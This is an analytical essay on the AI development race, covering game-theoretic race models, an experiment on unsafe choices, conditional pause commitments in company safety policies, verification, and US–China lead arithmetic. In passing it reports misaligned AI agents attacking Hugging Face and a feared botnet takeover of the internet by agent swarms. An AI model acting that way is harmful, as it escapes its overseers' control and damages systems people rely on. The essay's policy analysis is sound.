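Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about risk, disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three simple games in which two players decide whether to build something. Each player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other.

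Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. Your payoffs are then:

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You do not build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If *p* is 0%, this is an ordinary arms race. Building is always better for you, so both players build and end up at −1 when they could have had 0. If *p* is 100%, you should never build, and Grace calls the game a suicide race. In her middle case, where *p* is 50%, building alone gets you −1 and building together gets each player −6, so you should do whatever the other player does. The game is an arms race when *p* is below 45% and a suicide race when it is above 90%.

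Grace says these numbers are invented, and extinction would presumably be much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is scored as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the threshold above which building alone is no longer worthwhile falls from 45% to about 8%. The other threshold stays at 90%, and below it a player still does better to build if its rival is building. Between the two thresholds, the players have the same problem as in the Trust case, and each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the international race as a trust dilemma.

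The weak point is that players may disagree about *p*, the probability of extinction. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100, and you put *p* at 20% while your rival puts it at 2%. Your rival will build regardless of what you do, which makes you better off building too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race that the other players would rather avoid.

Grace also considers what happens if safety work helps a rival. In one of her examples, an opponent is racing as fast as it can and would make worse use of victory than you would. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Concentrating entirely on safety would cut your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Even so, if half your safety work carries over to your opponent, your best choice is to put everything into safety, because having the other side win with a half-safe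 AI is better for you than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe one.

The example depends heavily on that half. Friends told Grace that the other side might not use the research and that its values would probably be worse. But safety methods that are easy to copy would plausibly spread. If they do, a leader can make the developer that overtakes it safer.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that racing pays, because people can be wrong about their own interests. Grace imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. A city can't tell from the others' hurry whether its own horse contains treasure or soldiers.

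This works better for countries than for companies. As Grace herself wrote in TIME, it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a lot. Racing may benefit them even when it is bad for everyone else.

### How people behave in a race game

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

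In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned them more money that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, many times what anyone could earn in a round.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk under the 60% maximum.

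The researchers had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. They found no difference. Nor did people's general appetite for risk, which they had measured beforehand, predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions people made after the first round:

- **The rival's last move.** A rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next by about 80% to 90%, if the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe.
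- **Falling behind.** If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two full statistical models and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

The second pattern seems to have disappeared, or even reversed, among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings were exploratory and do not prove cause and effect. The participants were also members of the public playing for small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

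The result about the rival's last move is stronger. It implies that a follower that cuts corners may push a careful leader into doing the same. But if players copy each other, a leader that slows down may also make its followers more careful, contrary to the warning that they will catch up.

### The conditions in company policies

Anthropic's original safety policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),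 in force since July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The analysis mentions a second reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger very costly precautions or a pause.

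Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, denies that the old promise was ever unconditional. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving people a different impression. A LessWrong reader pointed to an earlier statement that developers would delay a model if its protections were not ready, and thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception for rivals into that statement.

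OpenAI's condition concerns safeguards. In April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things if it used this exception:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
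3. Check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

The third requirement may be easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has put a dangerous capability on the market without protection, a second unprotected model adds little to the harm. The fourth sets only a low minimum if the rival publishes open weights. The exception may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

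Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, saying that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's condition would matter most in a close race, when companies are also under the most pressure to cut corners. Only one company can have a significant lead at a time. If the American companies are usually about two months apart, there may often be no company with such a lead, and then a policy like Anthropic's would require nobody to pause. Even a company with a significant lead could start again once it had paused long enough to lose that lead.

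The condition does not prevent Anthropic from slowing down. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November even though it had no clear lead over Google and the policy would probably have allowed it to go ahead.

### How everyone can end up waiting

Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. If all three have paused, none has a reason to restart. But companies make these promises while they are training models, so each starts out waiting for the others, and all three can keep their promises without ever pausing.

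Fernández Domingos and Han analyse two strategies that differ only in their first move. One starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, and from the second round onwards both copy the rival's last move. Two players who start Safe therefore stay safe to the end of the race, while two who start Unsafe never become safe.

A company that will pause only if its rivals do could still try to start a wider pause by going first for a limited time. A leader two months ahead could stop for one month and announce that it will extend the pause only if its nearest rivals join. If they refuse, it restarts with a one-month lead. Losing a month would be a real sacrifice, but the company would find out whether its rivals meant what they had said about pausing, and it would still be ahead.

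A pause that depends on rivals works only if each company can tell whether the others have stopped. Outsiders cannot easily see a training run, and a company that suspects cheating has an excuse to restart.

### What verification and law could change

Verification helps most when each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Once inspectors can confirm to each side that its rival has stopped, neither has a reason to race. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could provide this confirmation among American companies.

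If building alone still pays, inspectors also need penalties behind them. In Grace's original game with a *p* of 20%, a player who builds while the other holds back gains 5. A penalty deters cheating if

d × F > 9 − 20p

where *d* is the chance of catching a cheat and *F* is the size of the penalty. Inspectors who always catch cheats need a penalty of more than 5, and those who catch half of them need one of more than 10. A government can fine a company or revoke its licence, but no court can do that to China or the United States. A treaty between them would have to rely on threats such as ending the agreement or cutting off trade in chips.

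In Armstrong and colleagues' model, inspections also carry a risk. If inspectors reveal how capable each side's AI systems are, a leader may discover that its rival is closer than it thought and cut its precautions. Inspectors would do better to confirm how much computing power a developer is using, or that it has completed its safety tests, without publishing how good its systems are. OpenAI's promise to publish its perplexity figures may improve public understanding, but under this model it could make the race slightly more dangerous.

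If a law bound every American developer, no company would have to slow down first, and none could gain on the others by refusing. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that this can explain why AI companies ask for regulation, since common rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. The law would not bind Chinese developers, but American companies could then use more of their seven-month lead over Chinese ones.

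To stop developers from making their restraint depend on their rivals, a law would have to set its own requirements. If it only made companies follow their own published policies, a company that used a condition about rivals in its policy would still be complying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's law on transparency in frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, says that the company's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

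Rules are also not useful at every level of risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study races in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback. Let *v* be an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one. When the prize is large and close, regulation improves matters only if the risk of a setback is between

1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v)

If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, the range is 33% to 78%. Taking the risk is better for everyone when the danger is below that range, while danger above it is great enough that developers learn to be careful without being told.

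The later experiment used the same speeds, and its maximum risks of 60% and 90% fall on either side of the 78% boundary. People chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels. Its payoffs were not identical to the earlier model's, so this is not an exact test, but it suggests that rules may be useful even where theory predicts people will restrain themselves.

Conditional restraint also gives rivals some influence over whether a developer slows down. Grace points out that if only fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. It is doubtful that the present American government would accept, but Google could make Anthropic a similar offer to stop at the same time, with evaluators checking compliance. Anthropic says it won't promise to pause because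 its rivals might carry on, and Google's offer would remove much of that reason.

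## Weighing the reply against the ratchet objection

The ratchet objection, that a leader's racing raises the level others inherit, holds only if followers depend on the leader for much of their progress. The reply assumes instead that followers can advance without the leader, since otherwise they could not overtake it when it slows down. Each assumption can be partly true, but they cannot both be fully true of the same follower.

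mtslive points out that the two assumptions sometimes come from the same people, who warn that China would overtake a slower United States and also say that Chinese companies copy American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the accusation of copying in a strong form, suggesting that Chinese developers have turned from researchers into "industrial-scale distillation outfits". If so, they are badly placed to take over the frontier. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

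The institute's evidence is that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. It thinks a regular cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. But two developers working separately at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart. A better test is whether followers change speed when the leader does. METR thinks Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, and followers have roughly kept up, as they would if they were copying. They also have their own AI tools, though, and may have sped up without copying.

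However, Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed by copying, they could skip most of those experiments. So Chinese companies probably depend on American ones for some of their pace and could sustain the rest on their own.

### Twelve months from a dangerous capability

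Suppose the leading developer is 12 months of normal progress away from some dangerous capability. Amodei described a possible example in September 2026. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In this example, the leader is all the leading American companies acting together, and the follower is a less careful Chinese developer seven months behind. If the leader races, it reaches the capability in month 12 and the follower in month 19.

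If the leader goes at half speed, it arrives in month 24. A follower that keeps its old pace arrives in month 19. A follower that loses everything it gained from drafting arrives no later than month 25.5, because with only its own resources it would be about 13.5 months behind a leader at normal speed.

| Leader's speed | Follower | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
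| Full | Either kind | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Three-quarter | Independent | Month 16 | Month 19 | 3 months |
| Three-quarter | Fully dependent | Month 16 | Month 23 | 7 months |
| Half | Independent | Month 24 | Month 19 | None (5 months behind) |
| Half | Fully dependent | Month 24 | Month 25.5 | 1.5 months |

If the leader slows to three-quarter speed, the dependent follower arrives in month 23, because copying the leader's model after the usual seven months is quicker than getting there alone.

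In each of these cases, slowing the leader either delays the follower's arrival or leaves its date unchanged. That date is what matters to someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse an open-weight model. But slowing the leader usually shortens its head start, which matters more to someone who mainly fears Chinese domination.

The trade-off between the two arguments is easy to calculate for a leader at half speed. Let *f* again be the share of its drafting gain that the follower loses. The follower arrives in month 19 + 6.5*f*, so:

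- by racing instead of slowing, the leader brings the follower's arrival forward by 6.5*f* months, which is the harm in the ratchet objection
- by slowing, the leader lets the follower arrive first by 5 − 6.5*f* months, which is the harm in the reply

The two harms always add up to five months. If *f* is 0, only the reply has force in this example. If *f* is a half, racing speeds up the follower by 3.25 months and slowing puts it ahead by 1.75. Once *f* is above about 0.77, the follower never gets in front. The five-month total depends on the dates chosen, but any dates give the same kind of trade-off.

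Both arguments can be strong if they concern different developers. Google has the computing power to advance alone, but a small Chinese company may not. Anthropic could therefore be helping the small company by racing, even if slowing down would let Google overtake Anthropic.

The real dates would be less regular than those in the table. scaling01 notes that developers launch models only every few weeks or months, so capability rises in steps and a follower could miss its expected month by the full time between releases. The racing leader might also be late. Parrack argues that pacing may slow a developer little overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A leader that raced and then had to stop for two months after an accident would arrive in month 14, only two months before one that went at three-quarter speed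 throughout.

### What the leader does in months 12 to 19

If the follower is independent, it builds the dangerous model in month 19 whatever the leader does. The case for racing then depends on how the leader would use the seven months when only it has such a model. It could find and fix the flaws the model can exploit, or learn how the model misbehaves. It could also train a stronger model.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much depends on this choice. It measures safety work in months of a company's entire research computing power, holding that power constant. Anthropic reported giving about 6% of its research computing power to safety, and the 20% and 50% shares are invented.

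| Leader's plan | Safety work by month 19 |
|---|---|
| Race throughout, 6% for safety | 1.1 |
| Half speed throughout, 6% for safety | 1.1 |
| Half speed throughout, 20% for safety | 3.8 |
| Race to month 12 with 6% for safety, then 50% | 4.2 |

Slowing down does not by itself produce safety work. A leader that went at half speed but left its safety research unchanged would gain only calendar time. Racing first and using the lead for safety work afterwards allows slightly more of that work than a slowdown with a 20% share, and some of it would involve the dangerous model itself. But if the follower lost a third of its drafting gain, a slow leader would have until about month 21 and could do just as much.

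The timing of the safety work also matters. In the last plan, the leader has done only 0.7 months' worth when its dangerous model arrives in month 12. A leader at half speed with a 20% share has done 4.8 months' worth when its model arrives in month 24. Racing is therefore riskier if the danger is that the leader loses control of its own model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, a leader.

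Companies could free up the resources without slowing everything down. IFP, the think tank behind the 13-month estimate, says that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today if companies shifted resources away from the riskiest automated research. In the example, safety's share would then rise a lot while the leader's speed changed only a little.

Until month 12, outsiders could not tell a company that intended to race throughout from one that intended to stop then and use up its lead. In that month the company could give the same reply again. If it stopped, the follower would catch up by month 19 and might then pull ahead at the next dangerous capability. The company would still have had a seven-month head start on the capability it had already reached, but that might not reassure it much if it was worried about the next one.

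Qian found a similar problem in Washington. Several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead of China so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

Anthropic, at least, gives a range. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping large-scale distillation. With a 12-month lead, an independent follower would reach the dangerous capability in month 24, at the same time as a leader at half speed. With a 24-month lead, the follower would arrive a year after that leader. If American companies ever had such a lead, the reply would be a poor reason not to go at half speed. It would be easier to believe that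 they were racing in order to slow down later if they said now how long a lead they would need.

### Cutting the rope

Blocking distillation weakens the ratchet, but it could eventually strengthen the reply. Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance has banned distillation and accepts being behind for now, because it has other revenue and wants to become self-sufficient. Other Chinese companies might do the same if they had no choice. The newspaper suggests that America may be better off with rivals that copy than with rivals that reach the frontier on their own.

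This worry seems reasonable over several years, but less so over one. In the example, a follower that suddenly lost access to American models would have to replace them within about two years for its independence to affect the result. Meanwhile, the restrictions would delay the spread of capabilities American companies already have.

AI Under Heaven argues that if Chinese laboratories could distil an American system capable of recursive self-improvement, China would never need to copy the United States again. The ratchet would then have given China the means to overtake it. According to Hindustan Times, researchers at Chinese laboratories doubt it would be so simple, because self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built.

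The researchers' point probably applies to distillation through an ordinary account. A company that copied a model this way might get one that is good at designing experiments, but it would still need chips and software to run them. A thief who took both the weights and the research software would be much better off. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

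### Whether good practice needs first place

A follower that copies a leader's capabilities may also copy its good habits, and this is part of Anthropic's case for staying ahead. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward "with more force". He admits in the same sentence that being ahead accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record over six years justifies the overall strategy, though the company has made many mistakes.

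Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, or from joint first, as Amodei concedes. So the benefit of being first is only the extra influence it brings. Anthropic has to weigh that influence against the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

The limited evidence favours Mowshowitz on influence. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators in September, and a month later Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points on the Intelligence Index, so a large lead cannot have persuaded OpenAI. Amodei's example of job candidates also depends on being an attractive employer, which the second-best laboratory in the world still is. A company two years behind would find it harder to influence anyone.

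It is less clear how much acceleration Anthropic would avoid by staying in second place. It would still buy chips, raise investors' expectations and give its rivals a reason to hurry. Chinese companies could distil whichever American model was best. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached a capability two months before OpenAI, staying behind OpenAI would delay the frontier by at most two months.

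A closer race also poses a risk to safety. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up and put more pressure on companies and governments as they make difficult choices about safety. The race models support the point about pressure, since a leader has more reason to cut precautions when a rival is close behind. A careful company that gave up its lead and tied for first could increase that pressure on the others, though if it raced ahead to escape the pressure, it would put the same pressure on whoever was second.

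Mowshowitz does not dismiss the fear of China. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. They disagree more about whether Anthropic's precautions are good enough that spreading them justifies some acceleration.

### Whether careful researchers sped up the field

Some critics in the AI safety community think that Anthropic's founders feared an AI race but did a good deal to start one, and that they were accelerating the field long before they started the company. At OpenAI, the founders helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and advanced methods of training models on human feedback. They then founded another company that competes on capability.

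Defenders answer that others would have built large language models anyway, and that it is better for people who worry about the risks to run the leading companies. They also argue that starting early gave everyone more time to study the intermediate models. Computer chips improve every year, so if researchers had discovered how to scale language models ten years later, they could have gone from weak models to very powerful ones much faster.

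The critics reply that chips would not have improved so quickly without the race. After ChatGPT, Nvidia and its suppliers invested far more in AI hardware. Both sides' claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to settle. My guess is that the early start did slow the later stages somewhat, but that the boom in chips has offset part of that slowdown.

A developer that reaches a capability first moves the frontier forward only by the extra time the next developer would have needed to reach it. The acceleration is therefore likely to be large when the next developer is far behind. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year, whereas today's leaders hold the top position for a few weeks. So the critics' charge is probably more serious for the early years than for now.

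Amodei would argue that time was worth less then, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the early ones. If he is right, restraint would have gained the most time in the years when researchers could have done the least with it. This defence does little to support the argument for racing now, because he thinks today's models are well worth studying.

The defence that someone else would have done it also works better for one person than for a group. OpenAI could have replaced a single engineer who refused to work on GPT-3, but the project might have taken much longer if all the company's safety-minded researchers had refused together. The same applies to investors and companies that each decide to join because they expect the others to go ahead.

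People who expected to make the race safer have underestimated before how much they would speed it up, and they could do so again. This history is evidence about their judgement, but it doesn't show what a company should do next. Anthropic cannot undo GPT-3, and Google would keep going if Anthropic closed.

### How much a foreign lead would matter

Many American officials treat losing the lead as decisive in itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

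Whether every month counts depends on what a country can do with a month's lead. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's defences, and would survive the next release. In his example, the lead would matter a great deal if China could hack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. A Chinese model that ranked first in October and second in November would not give China that power.

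Some of the danger does not depend on China being ahead. Taiwan recorded an average of 2.6 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, and AI Under Heaven raises concerns about what China could do to the island with an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. In the example, China would have such an agent in month 19 even if the Americans had raced and were seven months ahead. The American lead would make Taiwan safer only if defenders had used it to prepare.

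Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies.

The contradiction is smaller than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei can fear both an accident in a Chinese lab and Chinese domination without knowing which is more likely. But Bauschard is right that racing does not protect against both equally. An American company that wins by taking more risk with its own model reduces the chance of Chinese domination but raises the chance that nobody is in control.

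A very large American lead has its own dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about what Chinese leaders would do, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the largest possible lead, since a 24-month lead would give China more reason to act than a seven-month one.

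Parrack thinks the United States could accept parity with China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If China used half of its computing power for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left over to run AI. It could then run several defending agents for every attacking one. But having more agents would not always make up for having worse ones. If only the best model can find a certain flaw, a hundred copies of a weaker model may miss it.

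The size of the gap therefore matters. In the half-speed example with an independent follower, China is 2.5 months of normal progress ahead when it reaches the dangerous capability in month 19. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the Chinese model can do tasks about 1.5 times as long. Parrack's extra agents might well compensate for that advantage in many kinds of work.

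American companies could also catch up again. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that rate, it would close a 2.5-month gap in about three months. This estimate is a guess, and recovery could take longer because the Chinese laboratory would have more capable AI systems doing its research during those months.

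Qian examines several advantages that people expect China to use if the United States slows down, and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the surplus into computing power without more advanced chips. Some Chinese researchers return home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Neither advantage is likely to change who leads during a slowdown of a year or two.

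A slowdown could also end before China got ahead. In the example, a leader at half speed and an independent follower are level in month 14. If the leader returned to full speed then, both would reach the dangerous capability in month 19. To allow for Chinese models that outsiders had not seen, the leader could instead return to full speed in month 12 and reach the capability in month 18. It would give up six months of its seven-month lead in exchange for six more months of safety work before its own dangerous model existed. A government planning this would need to decide beforehand which test results would end the slowdown, and have a good estimate of what Chinese companies had not yet released.
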